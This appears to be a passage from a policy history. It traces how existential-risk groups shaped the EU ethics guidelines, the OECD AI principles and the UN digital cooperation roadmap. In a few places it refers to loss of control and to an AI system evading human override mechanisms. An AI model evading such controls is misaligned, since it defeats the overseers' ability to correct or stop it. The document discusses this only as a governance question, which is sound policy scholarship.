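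The vocabulary of the passage also points to Metzinger. The draft called for investment in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy" and mentioned "unknown unknowns" and an ethics of risk. Metzinger's *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* uses nearly the same expressions. The charter expands a lecture he gave at the European Parliament in October 2017, so some of the wording could have moved from the draft into the charter. But the worry about artificial suffering is certainly his. He wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk because nobody yet has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that copying a suffering system could multiply the harm enormously.

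On other points Metzinger's views were close to those of the existential-risk organizations. He argued for binding safety standards in every country that invests in AI research, because companies could otherwise move their work to wherever the rules were weakest, but he thought such an agreement highly unlikely. The European Parliament published his lecture in a collection with essays by Miles Brundage, then at FHI, and Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about existential risk. So Metzinger, who did the most for long-term concerns in the expert group, knew the field but did not work for any of its organizations.

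### What remained in April 2019

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The commenters disagreed about advanced AI in much the same way as the group's members did, so the consultation did not settle the matter. Smuha recalls that no subject caused more discussion and the members debated it "until the last hour of the last meeting".

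She adds that most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial moral agents were such risks, which helps to explain the compromise. The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission released on 8 April 2019, keep the general point in the main text and move the examples into a footnote.

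| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Potential longer-term concerns | The same |
| Examples | Three in the main text, each with its own explanation | Five in one footnote, without explanation: AGI, artificial consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI |
| Size of the risk | Perhaps very unlikely, but possibly very harmful | High impact, with uncertain prospects |
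| Loss of alignment with human values | Explained as a danger of self-improving AI | Not mentioned |
| Request | Keep the risks in mind and invest in understanding them | Keep the risks in mind and assess them regularly |
| Disagreement | A note that the members had not agreed | A remark that some people accept the examples and many others find them unrealistic |

Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" and left only a hint in a footnote. They exaggerated, since a short section survived. Their version of the footnote also differs from the published one, probably because they translated it into German and a colleague translated it back. Metzinger also exaggerated when he complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" in an April 2019 opinion piece, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

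He had still lost most of what he wanted. The final text mentions certain concerns without explaining how any of them could come about, and it no longer includes the request for money. A regular assessment could have been useful, but the experts did not suggest who should carry it out or how often.

The new footnote includes the term "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy, the main funder of FHI, had introduced in 2016 for AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. Few people outside that circle used the term in 2019, which suggests that someone familiar with Open Philanthropy's work had a say in the final wording. No public record shows who it was. Such influence would be a very small success, because the term appears in a list of things that many people find unrealistic.

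### The reported threat to withdraw

Klöver and Fanta reported that Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The reporters quoted neither of them and did not identify their source. They had interviewed Metzinger, who was on the losing side of the argument, so the story may have come from him.

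Neither Dignum nor Floridi seems to have published an account of the episode. EUobserver later questioned Floridi, but the replies it printed are about his funding from Google and other companies. The story is plausible in his case, since he had argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. It also fits Smuha's recollection that opinions on AGI often did not divide between companies and everyone else. This does not prove that he made the threat. If he and Dignum did make it, they settled for less than they had demanded, since both signed even though the heading and a paragraph remained.

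Floridi's influence elsewhere in the guidelines is much easier to prove. The draft included a principle of "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it. In a footnote, the experts credited the concept to a 2018 paper by Floridi and others. Explicability became one of the four ethical principles in the final version. No comparable evidence exists for any existential-risk organization's part in the guidelines.

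Häggström tried to save the material on long-term risks. He wrote on his blog in April 2019 that he had commented on the draft in January and helped Metzinger prepare some text towards the end of the group's work. None of it reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment, including the complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed.

### Tallinn and CSER

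CSER announced on the day the guidelines were published that Tallinn had been one of the 52 experts, and that its researchers Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin had "contributed advice" to the group. It listed the guidelines' seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, and noted that the Commission and the *Financial Times* had welcomed them. It did not claim that any of the three had proposed a particular sentence or mention the long-term passage.

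CSER had little reason to hide a success, since its staff had worked for years to get long-term risks into official documents. The most likely explanations are that its staff had not shaped the passage or that they considered the result too weak to publicize. They may also have wanted to keep the group's discussions private.

Tallinn signed the final text, as every member did. The Commission's list of members gave his affiliation as Ambient Sound Investments, his investment firm, so he may be one of the 23 company representatives that Klöver and Fanta counted. Under the four-step test of influence, his membership shows that he was present but not that he gave recorded input. Belfield and Avin did give input, but CSER's announcement does not specify what they advised. Their colleagues at CSER therefore cannot claim the group's results as their own, even though Tallinn, one of CSER's founders,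 was a full member.

### Red lines

The argument over long-term risks was part of a wider dispute about what the guidelines should forbid. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up red lines. They held several workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

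According to EUobserver, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger recalled that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed in. By December 2018 the public draft already had the milder heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and it came with a warning that the list might be shortened or edited. Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, for the removal of the term "red lines". Bonefeld-Dahl declined to answer Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver's requests for comment. EUobserver's report quotes her as calling the group very diverse and herself a strong believer in that diversity.

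Metzinger concluded that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles, but the published text does not quite support him. As Smuha points out, the final guidelines state that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other goals. They also say that developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable compromise exists. But each company still decides whether its own system breaks these rules. A ban on scoring citizens would have been much easier for outsiders to check.

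### The charge of ethics washing

In his opinion piece, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", though he also considered them the best in the world. He accused companies of organizing debates on ethics to buy time and delay or prevent effective laws. He called the phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, and argued that robust and reliable AI would make an unethical company better at behaving unethically. He thought the Commission was using ethics to decorate an investment strategy.

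The Commission's own presentation gave him some support. Its vice president Andrus Ansip called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe" (*EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence*, 2019). Casiraghi (2023), in a study of ethics advice in the EU, traces the complaint to the expert group on biotechnology that the Commission set up in 1991. A Green member of the European Parliament wrote in 1992 that many campaigners saw that group as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". In 1997 the Commission replaced it with the European Group on Ethics, which two decades later gave the AI experts their first theoretical material.

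Smuha thinks critics who wanted binding rules should have complained to the Commission, not to the experts, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the Commission had never promised to refrain from new ones. She reports that the group responded to the criticism by setting up a small legal task force, which separated legal duties from ethical ones throughout the text. Under the final definition, AI is trustworthy only if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts also included a new paragraph explaining that trust concerns the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself.

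Her strongest reply is that the same experts later recommended laws. The evidence on delay is more mixed. The group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta thought this suited DigitalEurope well. That supports a charge of delay, but only of some months. The Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines appeared, which makes it hard to argue that ethics had replaced regulation. Metzinger could fairly answer that complaints from him and others had helped to bring about the proposal.

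### The policy recommendations of June 2019

The group published 33 policy recommendations on 26 June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for preparing them, although they disagreed about how much new law Europe needed. The experts asked the EU to consider binding rules on the critical concerns from the guidelines and mandatory duties for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Under these duties, developers would have to keep records that let others trace a decision, open their systems to audits, and accept checks before putting them into use.

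The experts also called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, which brought back one of Metzinger's red lines within three months. Pachl nevertheless called the part on regulation "rather watered-down". Over its final year, the group tested the guidelines with organizations and turned them into a checklist for companies. According to the European Commission, its mandate ended in July 2020.

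### The White Paper and its respondents

Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for comment. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI, with checks before a product went on sale. A use would normally count as high-risk only if it was in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and was also risky in itself.

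Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh reviewed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They considered the checks before sale its strongest proposal, but thought the division into high and low risk was too crude because software built for one purpose easily spreads to others. They complained that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the expert group, had not waited for its final results, and had left members to read about it in the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

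The Commission maintains that the group's recommendations served as a resource for the White Paper. The two accounts are compatible, since officials could have used the published recommendations without consulting the group's members. Even Metzinger did not list long-term risks among the White Paper's omissions. He and Coeckelbergh focused on autonomous weapons, the training of ethicists and the private sector.

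CSER, FLI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) all responded to the public consultation, which closed in June. CSER's response, to which Belfield contributed, supported compulsory assessments of high-risk AI by independent testing centres and urged the Commission not to weaken the plan. The researchers' requests were more practical than in 2016, when FHI advised the White House against regulating for long-term concerns. They could now support a law for existing products because they expected that the EU could later extend its testing methods to more capable systems.

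The consultation is weak evidence of CSER's influence. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses, and CSER was defending an idea that was already in the White Paper. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had praised the same idea in April. The Commission kept the assessments in its proposed law but let the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, which was weaker than the independent testing CSER had stressed.

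### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission said that the requirements for high-risk systems came from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had tested. EUobserver found that the Commission had used five of the guidelines' seven requirements. The Commission had left out social and environmental wellbeing as "too vague for a legal act". The preamble to the final Act lists all seven, but as non-binding principles.

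The critical concerns had more varied fates:

| Subject | Expert group, 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A critical concern in April, a proposed ban in June | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people by face or body | A critical concern | Police use in public places, in real time, banned with exceptions |
| AI that passes for human | A critical concern | Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
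| Autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| Long-term concerns | A short passage asking for regular assessment | No equivalent in the 2021 proposal |

Three of Metzinger's four red lines became law in some form after he had failed to get them into a voluntary document. The expert group contributed to this, as did the European Parliament, digital rights groups and widespread unease about China's scoring of its citizens.

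The available evidence does not show that the existential-risk organizations brought about any of this. The requirements on data, records and human oversight would have been in the guidelines without Tallinn, because companies, consumer groups and academics all supported them. These requirements may still help with more advanced AI, since a company that has to keep logs and let a person stop a medical system gains experience it could use with a more capable one. But that benefit is only a hope, and it would be just as likely if CSER had never sent advice.

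The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models have a separate origin. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its purpose and set no special duties for general-purpose models. FLI argued from 2021 that the law should cover them, and that argument became much easier to make after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The final Act imposes extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, and its preamble mentions problems of control and alignment with human intentions. This wording is much closer to the footnote the experts deleted in 2019 than to anything they kept, but no known document links the footnote to the Act.

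The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024) on the day the European Parliament approved the AI Act. In it, FLI claimed "a central role" in the deliberations on how the law treats risks from AI. The claim concerns a campaign with paid policy staff while the law was being drafted. The manifesto also lists the Asilomar principles among FLI's achievements, but does not mention the expert group or its response to the White Paper.

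## The OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) convened an AI expert group, AIGO, in 2018, the same year the European Commission appointed Jaan Tallinn to its own expert group. AIGO's participant list includes nobody from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). These existential-risk organizations were therefore absent when the OECD prepared its AI principles, which governments adopted and some later used in laws and national strategies.

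### How AIGO's proposal became a recommendation

According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), work on the text began in May 2018, when a committee of government delegates on digital policy agreed to form a group of experts to scope the principles. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes this group as informal. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted one meeting and the AI ministry of the United Arab Emirates another. The programme of the World Government Summit, a yearly event in Dubai, lists the last one.

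The experts then passed their final document to the committee. Government delegates drew on it to draft the Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May, and 42 countries adopted the principles (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China and other countries outside the OECD, welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation.

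A member of AIGO therefore had less control over the final wording than a member of the EU's expert group, who could refuse to sign. But 42 governments committed themselves politically to the OECD's text, while the EU guidelines were only the advice of 52 experts.

### Who had a seat

By a count of the OECD's participant list, AIGO had 55 members:

| Route into the group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
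| National governments | 31, from 23 countries | Mostly officials, with a few academics |
| European Commission | 2 | Officials |
| Business council | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
| Trade union council | 2 | UNI Global Union |
| Civil society council | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Technical council | 1 | IEEE, the engineers' association |
| Invited experts | 13 | OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, UNESCO |

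The OECD also thanks 17 other people who contributed to the group or its subgroups. None of the 72 people is listed under FLI, CSER, FHI, GovAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The four councils are standing bodies through which the OECD consults outsiders, so an organization that already belonged to one had an advantage. Marc Rotenberg, who set up the civil society council, ran a privacy group and had worked with the OECD for years. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum took part as an invited expert. Privacy campaigners were thus well represented, but those concerned with existential risk had no similar history with the OECD.

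They could still have joined through a government, because governments did not have to send officials. Japan sent two professors, New Zealand a university lecturer and Slovenia an AI researcher. Britain, where CSER, FHI and GovAI were based, sent a civil servant from its Office for AI. No public record seems to show whether any of the three asked for a place. The OECD was willing to hear from laboratories working on advanced AI, and invited both OpenAI and DeepMind.

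### Members who might have shared the concerns

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was the person most likely to raise long-term concerns. OpenAI wanted to build AGI and had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with FHI and CSER earlier in 2018. Verity Harding co-led the ethics unit of DeepMind, whose researchers had worked with FHI on safety.

The Future Society had better access to AIGO than any other allied body, with two of its people in the group. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of The Future Society, represented it, and the OECD listed him under The Future Society's AI Initiative. Cyrus Hodes, another co-founder of that initiative, sat for the United Arab Emirates, whose AI minister he advised. Both men also helped run a yearly round table on AI governance at the World Government Summit, where AIGO held its last meeting.

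Their access is much better documented than their arguments. The OECD (2019) published AIGO's deliberations as a policy paper, which presents a common definition of an AI system and a framework for the stages of its life, from design to operation. Each subject had its own subgroup. A Mexican telecoms regulator and a Slovenian researcher moderated the one on the definition, and an American official and a French research director moderated the one on the life cycle. No public record seems to attribute a proposal inside AIGO to Clark, Harding, Miailhe or Hodes. Under the four-step test of influence, they reached only the first step, presence.

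### The expert network of 2020

In July 2019 the committee decided to set up a successor, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI). It first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, when the OECD also launched its AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of national policies and data on AI. The OECD's membership book for the network lists 62 members by one count, and again none of them worked for FLI, CSER, FHI or GovAI. Clark, Harding, Miailhe and Hodes were all members.

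The book also includes Lisa Dyer, policy director of the Partnership on AI, who presented the Partnership's work on best practice for safety. FHI and FLI were partners in the Partnership, so they had at most an indirect link to the network through her.

The OECD's (2020) overview of the meeting is the best clue to what Clark thought worth telling governments, though it gives only the subjects and not the arguments. He explained how OpenAI had handled the release of GPT-2 and how it used model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. He also spoke about policy challenges in general, and he and Miailhe took part in a panel on the Observatory's priorities. The overview does not list Harding as a speaker.

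The concern about GPT-2 was a near-term one, that people might use a language model for fraud or propaganda, not that a system might escape its operators' control.

Another member, the Prague company GoodAI, had an even more direct interest in the long term, describing itself as one of the few companies in the world whose long-term goal was AGI. Yet according to GoodAI (2020), its policy director, Marek Havrda, went to Paris with a proposal to use social science methods to monitor how AI affects wellbeing and fundamental freedoms. Such monitoring would be useful for a benefits system or a recruitment program but has little to do with human-level AI.

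The agenda probably encouraged such proposals. The network's priorities for 2020 were to classify AI systems, explain how companies could apply the principles, and advise governments on the policy recommendations. Someone from CSER would have found it hard to raise superintelligence under any of these, except perhaps classification.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, partly inspired by the UN's panel on climate change. In the Recommendation, the OECD told its committee to take the plan into account. The plan led to the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. Its members merged it with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.

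The Global Partnership on AI began with working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, who had led the IEEE's ethics initiative, co-chaired the responsible AI group. Most of Bengio's warnings about loss of control came in 2023 or later. The available evidence does not show that anyone from FLI, CSER, FHI or GovAI belonged to the 2020 working groups, but it is too limited to rule this out.

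### The principle on robustness, security and safety

The Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations for governments. The fourth principle, on robustness, security and safety, comes closest to the concerns of the existential-risk organizations. In a later report to ministers, the OECD (2024) quoted the wording of 2019, which had three parts:

1. AI systems should work properly throughout their life cycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".
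2. The people responsible should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that they can analyse its results and answer questions about it.
3. They should manage risks systematically at every stage, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias.

The principle applies from the planning and design stage of an AI system's life cycle, so a laboratory has duties before it releases anything. This goes further than the trade rules Cihon had relied on. The principle also covers misuse, the subject of the FHI and CSER paper.

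However, apart from allowing for "context", the principle applies the same standard to a spam filter as to a system that outperforms people at most work. It doesn't specify who decides which risks are unreasonable, or whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is an unreasonable risk. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risks at least called for efforts in proportion to the expected impact. The OECD's conditions mostly concern how people use a system and the environment it operates in, whereas the researchers at FHI worried about a system that works as designed and pursues the wrong goal.

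The 2019 safety principle also did not mention stopping a system. The nearest phrase was "capacity for human determination", which the OECD listed as a safeguard in its principle on human rights and fairness. In the preamble, governments recognise that future uses of AI and their implications "may be hard to foresee", but they go on to say that trustworthy AI will spread more easily and do not call for anyone to prepare for surprises.

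A more useful recommendation was that governments consider long-term public investment in research on trustworthy AI, including "challenging technical issues". A ministry could cite it to justify funding the safety research that FHI, FLI and MIRI had requested from the White House in 2016, but could also follow it without funding any of that research.

Governments have mostly applied the safety principle to existing products, through sensible measures that did not require a theory of superintelligence. The examples the OECD gave ministers included Canada's requirement that federal bodies assess automated systems before launching them, a national data dictionary in Türkiye, and laws on self-driving cars in countries such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

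### The AI Futures group of 2023

By 2023 the existential-risk organizations were taking part in the OECD's work on AI. On 13 July the OECD held the first meeting of an Expert Group on AI Futures, with 54 members from at least 21 countries. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom MIRI had quoted to the White House, was one of its three chairs. The others were Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had advised FLI and served on the EU's expert group, and Michael Schönstein, a German official who had been a member of AIGO.

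The attendance list published by the OECD (2023) includes Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk. It also includes people with different priorities, such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present effects on society, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now. Virginia Dignum, who reportedly opposed the long-term passage in the EU guidelines, also took part.

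The experts met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. According to the summary, they disagreed about whether AGI is possible, what effects it might have (including "existential risks"), and how much attention such questions deserve compared with the harms of existing AI. One member suggested narrowing the disagreement about how likely existential risks are, so that governments could act effectively.

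They also agreed to respect the differences between members instead of forcing a moderate consensus. Unlike in the EU group, a minority could therefore keep a subject in the discussion without persuading everyone else. The drawback was that the group had no principles to draft. Its task was to review possible risks and benefits, build scenarios around the most important ones and suggest priorities for governments to consider.

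The work of 2016–2020 probably did not lead to these seats. The group met eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when many governments had begun to ask about more powerful AI, and the OECD explained that few international bodies were looking at AI's future. Years of evidence and conferences may have made Aguirre's and Ó hÉigeartaigh's names familiar, but the OECD did not connect the invitations with that work in its account of the meeting.

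The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has stayed involved. In its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), addressed to President Macron of France, FLI said that its staff "actively participate in the OECD's Expert Groups". It also asked that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI incorporate the OECD's work on risk thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The expert groups now advise a working party of government delegates, which the OECD created in 2022 and also calls AIGO. The OECD's *About AIGO* describes this advisory role as informal.

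### The 2024 revision

On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the Recommendation. The safety principle changed more than its title suggests:

| Subject | 2019 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe operation | No unreasonable safety risk | No unreasonable safety or security risks |
| Stopping a system | Nothing | Mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
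| False information | Nothing | Mechanisms to protect the integrity of information, where technically feasible |
| Tracing decisions and managing risk | In this principle | In the principle on accountability |

The rule on stopping a system is the closest the OECD's principles have come to addressing long-term concerns. The OECD explained the proposed addition by pointing to the debate about whether people might lose control of AI, which had featured prominently at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Governments adopted the addition in 2024, eight years after officials in Washington had set that concern aside.

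Credit for the new sentence is harder to assign. The OECD traced it to the summit's discussions and did not credit any organization. FLI says it was a key civil society participant at the summit, but so many governments and companies took part that its influence is impossible to measure. FLI, CSER and GovAI also had people in the AI Futures group by then, but the OECD did not mention that group when it explained the sentence.

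The revised text matters because governments use it. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the principles in their national strategies. The most concrete example is the definition of an AI system, which one of AIGO's subgroups had worked on in 2018. The OECD updated the definition in 2023, partly to reflect that some systems keep changing after release, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the new version.

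The new sentence on control is more modest than what the IEEE committee on superintelligence recommended in 2016. It requires mechanisms only "as appropriate" and does not say who should provide them. The committee had wanted the systems themselves to accept correction. An override is of little use against a system that can evade it, and the OECD does not ask developers to show that their systems would not do so.

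## The United Nations and the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation

Although none of the existential-risk organizations took part in preparing the OECD's principles, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped lead a United Nations consultation on AI with the governments of Finland and France. The results went into the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020, in which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multistakeholder advisory body on AI. He did not form that body until October 2023, and none of the aims he had announced for it concerned long-term risk.

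The process ran through several bodies with similar names:

| Date | Step | FLI's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 to June 2019 | The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation writes its report | No seat |
| December 2019 to spring 2020 | Eight round-table groups discuss the report | Co-champion of the group on AI |
| June 2020 | Guterres publishes the Roadmap | By its own account, recommended the advisory body with its fellow champions |
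| October 2023 to September 2024 | The High-level Advisory Body on AI meets and reports | Jaan Tallinn, an FLI board member, serves in a personal capacity |
| September 2024 | Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact | Sent feedback and organized a consultation beforehand |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | The General Assembly creates a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, which both begin work | A speaker at a side event cites one of its projects |

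### The Panel and recommendation 3C

Guterres convened the High-level Panel to suggest how governments, companies, academics and civil society could cooperate on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists the other members, who included several ministers, the economist Jean Tirole and Vinton Cerf, a designer of the internet who worked for Google. None represented an existential-risk organization. The nearest link was Edson Prestes, a Brazilian roboticist who belonged to the IEEE committee on building human values into machines, to which Tallinn had also belonged.

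The Panel met in person three times and gave Guterres its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. In Recommendation 3C, on AI, the Panel said that autonomous systems should be designed so that their decisions could be explained and humans would be accountable for their use. It called for audits and certification to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards developed jointly by governments and other groups. It also said that life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines.

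Under this recommendation, a hospital that used a program to rank patients for transplants would have to be able to explain the ranking. An auditor could check the program against a shared standard, and a doctor would make the final choice. These rules are sensible for a program with a limited job, but they do less about loss of control, the danger that most worried FLI.

The Panel put recommendation 3C under the heading of human rights and human agency, and covered trust, security and stability separately. FLI therefore joined a discussion of AI that already focused mainly on rights and accountability.

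### What a co-champion did

Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to Guterres, ran the follow-up to the panel's report. According to the United Nations' *Follow-up to the Report of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2020), his office sent the report to some 400 stakeholders, including every member state, and received almost 100 responses. Many respondents offered to lead or join a discussion. The UN then set up eight virtual round-table groups, which began to meet in December 2019. One of them covered recommendation 3C.

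Each group had "champions" and "key constituents". According to Guterres's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, the champions coordinated and led the groups. The UN chose them for their experience and earlier dealings with the Panel, and to balance regions and types of organization. The UN did not specify who made the final choice, but Hochschild's office ran the process, so it probably made the selection or advised Guterres on it.

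The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes in *Global AI governance at the UN* that the UN invited it to co-champion the work on AI, whereas the UN says it picked champions from organizations that had volunteered. Both could be true if FLI offered to take part and Hochschild's office then asked it to lead.

FLI met the criteria fairly well. It could point to the Asilomar principles, and its chair, Max Tegmark, had spoken at UN headquarters with Nick Bostrom in October 2015. The need for balance probably helped too. FLI names its partners as Finland, France, the UN data unit Global Pulse, UNESCO and Hochschild's office, so it was the only member from civil society.

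Leading a group presumably let a champion influence which proposals the group discussed, but Guterres issued the Roadmap in his own name and did not need the champions' approval. A champion therefore could not hold up the text as a member of the EU's expert group could, though FLI shared the work with only five partners.

A 2026 FLI paper by Bello dates FLI's appointment as co-champion to 2021, which is too late. The UN had a list of champions and key constituents by 24 April 2020. The round tables supplied material for the Roadmap, which is dated 29 May 2020 in the official UN record (United Nations, *Road map for digital cooperation*, 2020) and which Guterres presented on 11 June. FLI must therefore have become a co-champion by the spring of 2020, probably when the groups started. The 2021 date may reflect the work of carrying out the Roadmap, on which the UN published a progress update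 in April 2021.

### What went into the Roadmap

FLI says that it and its partners recommended a multistakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation with three aims:

1. Build the world's capacity to develop and use AI.
2. Address the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions.
3. Use AI to support the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment by 2030.

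The UN's one-page summary of the Roadmap's section on AI contains the same three aims in almost identical words. The match shows that FLI accepted the aims, but not who wrote them. Guterres may have adopted the champions' text, or FLI may have copied the list from the summary, since it wrote its account several years later, while looking ahead to a 2024 UN summit.

Guterres confirmed the round tables' general influence, writing that he had carefully considered their advice in preparing the main part of the Roadmap. By the four-step test of influence, the group on AI probably got some of its proposals adopted. FLI's share of that influence is much less certain, because no published account attributes a particular proposal to it. The UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI, says that its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics also contributed to the Roadmap.

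The idea of an international body on AI also predated the Roadmap. France, one of FLI's fellow champions, helped launch the Global Partnership on AI in the same month as the Roadmap. Guterres might well have proposed an advisory body even if FLI had not taken part.

Long-term concerns are hard to find in the Roadmap. According to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, Guterres identified three main problems: too few people, particularly from developing countries, were represented in global discussions of AI; the many AI initiatives lacked coordination; and public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology. An advisory body of governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups would share good practice, exchange views on standards and compliance, and advise on AI that was "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and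 promotes peace".

"Safe" is the only word in that phrase that bears directly on loss of control, and any other organization in the process could have asked for it. The summary also warns that AI can compromise the "safety and agency of users". That concern applies to people who use existing products, and a company could respect its users while racing to build something it could not control. Even the Asilomar list had kept five principles on longer-term issues.

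FLI still had a reason to support the plan, since it argues that the UN is the only organization in which every country can discuss AI governance. This matters for concerns about an AI race because the United States and China both belong to the UN, while China is not a member of the OECD. A general body with no mandate on long-term risk could also have taken up the subject later, but FLI could not count on that because the body's members would decide what to discuss.

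### From a promise to an advisory body

Guterres committed less firmly to the advisory body than to some of his other plans. eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap*, a digest of the proposals, ranks them by the strength of his wording. He wrote that he "will establish" a coalition on digital inclusion but only that he "intend[s] to establish" the AI body. He used the same weaker wording for his plan to appoint a Technology Envoy in 2021 to lead the UN's work on the subject.

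The envoy's office then had no permanent head from early 2021 until mid-2022, when Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had helped run the High-level Panel's secretariat, became envoy. The vacancy may explain part of the delay in creating the advisory body. The United Nations' web page on the Roadmap lists progress updates from April 2021 and July 2022, and the body did not yet exist on either date.

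Guterres formed the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, 40 months after the Roadmap and 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing suggests that public alarm about chatbots contributed more to the body's creation than the original proposal did. The Roadmap still mattered to some extent, because it gave Guterres a plan he had already announced. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's own report, traces its origin to the 2020 proposal.

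The membership was more useful to the existential-risk organizations than the Roadmap's wording had been. The roughly 40 members included Tallinn and Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group over the passage on long-term concerns. Members served in a personal capacity. They presented their final report of September 2024 as a majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

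The report gave figures for the problem of representation that Guterres had identified in 2020. It counted the countries that belonged to each of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 in none. Most of the 118 were poorer countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

The Advisory Body recommended seven measures. Two of them soon became institutions:

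- **A scientific panel.** Independent experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's abilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, partly on the model of the UN's panel on climate change. They would also report on new risks as these emerged.
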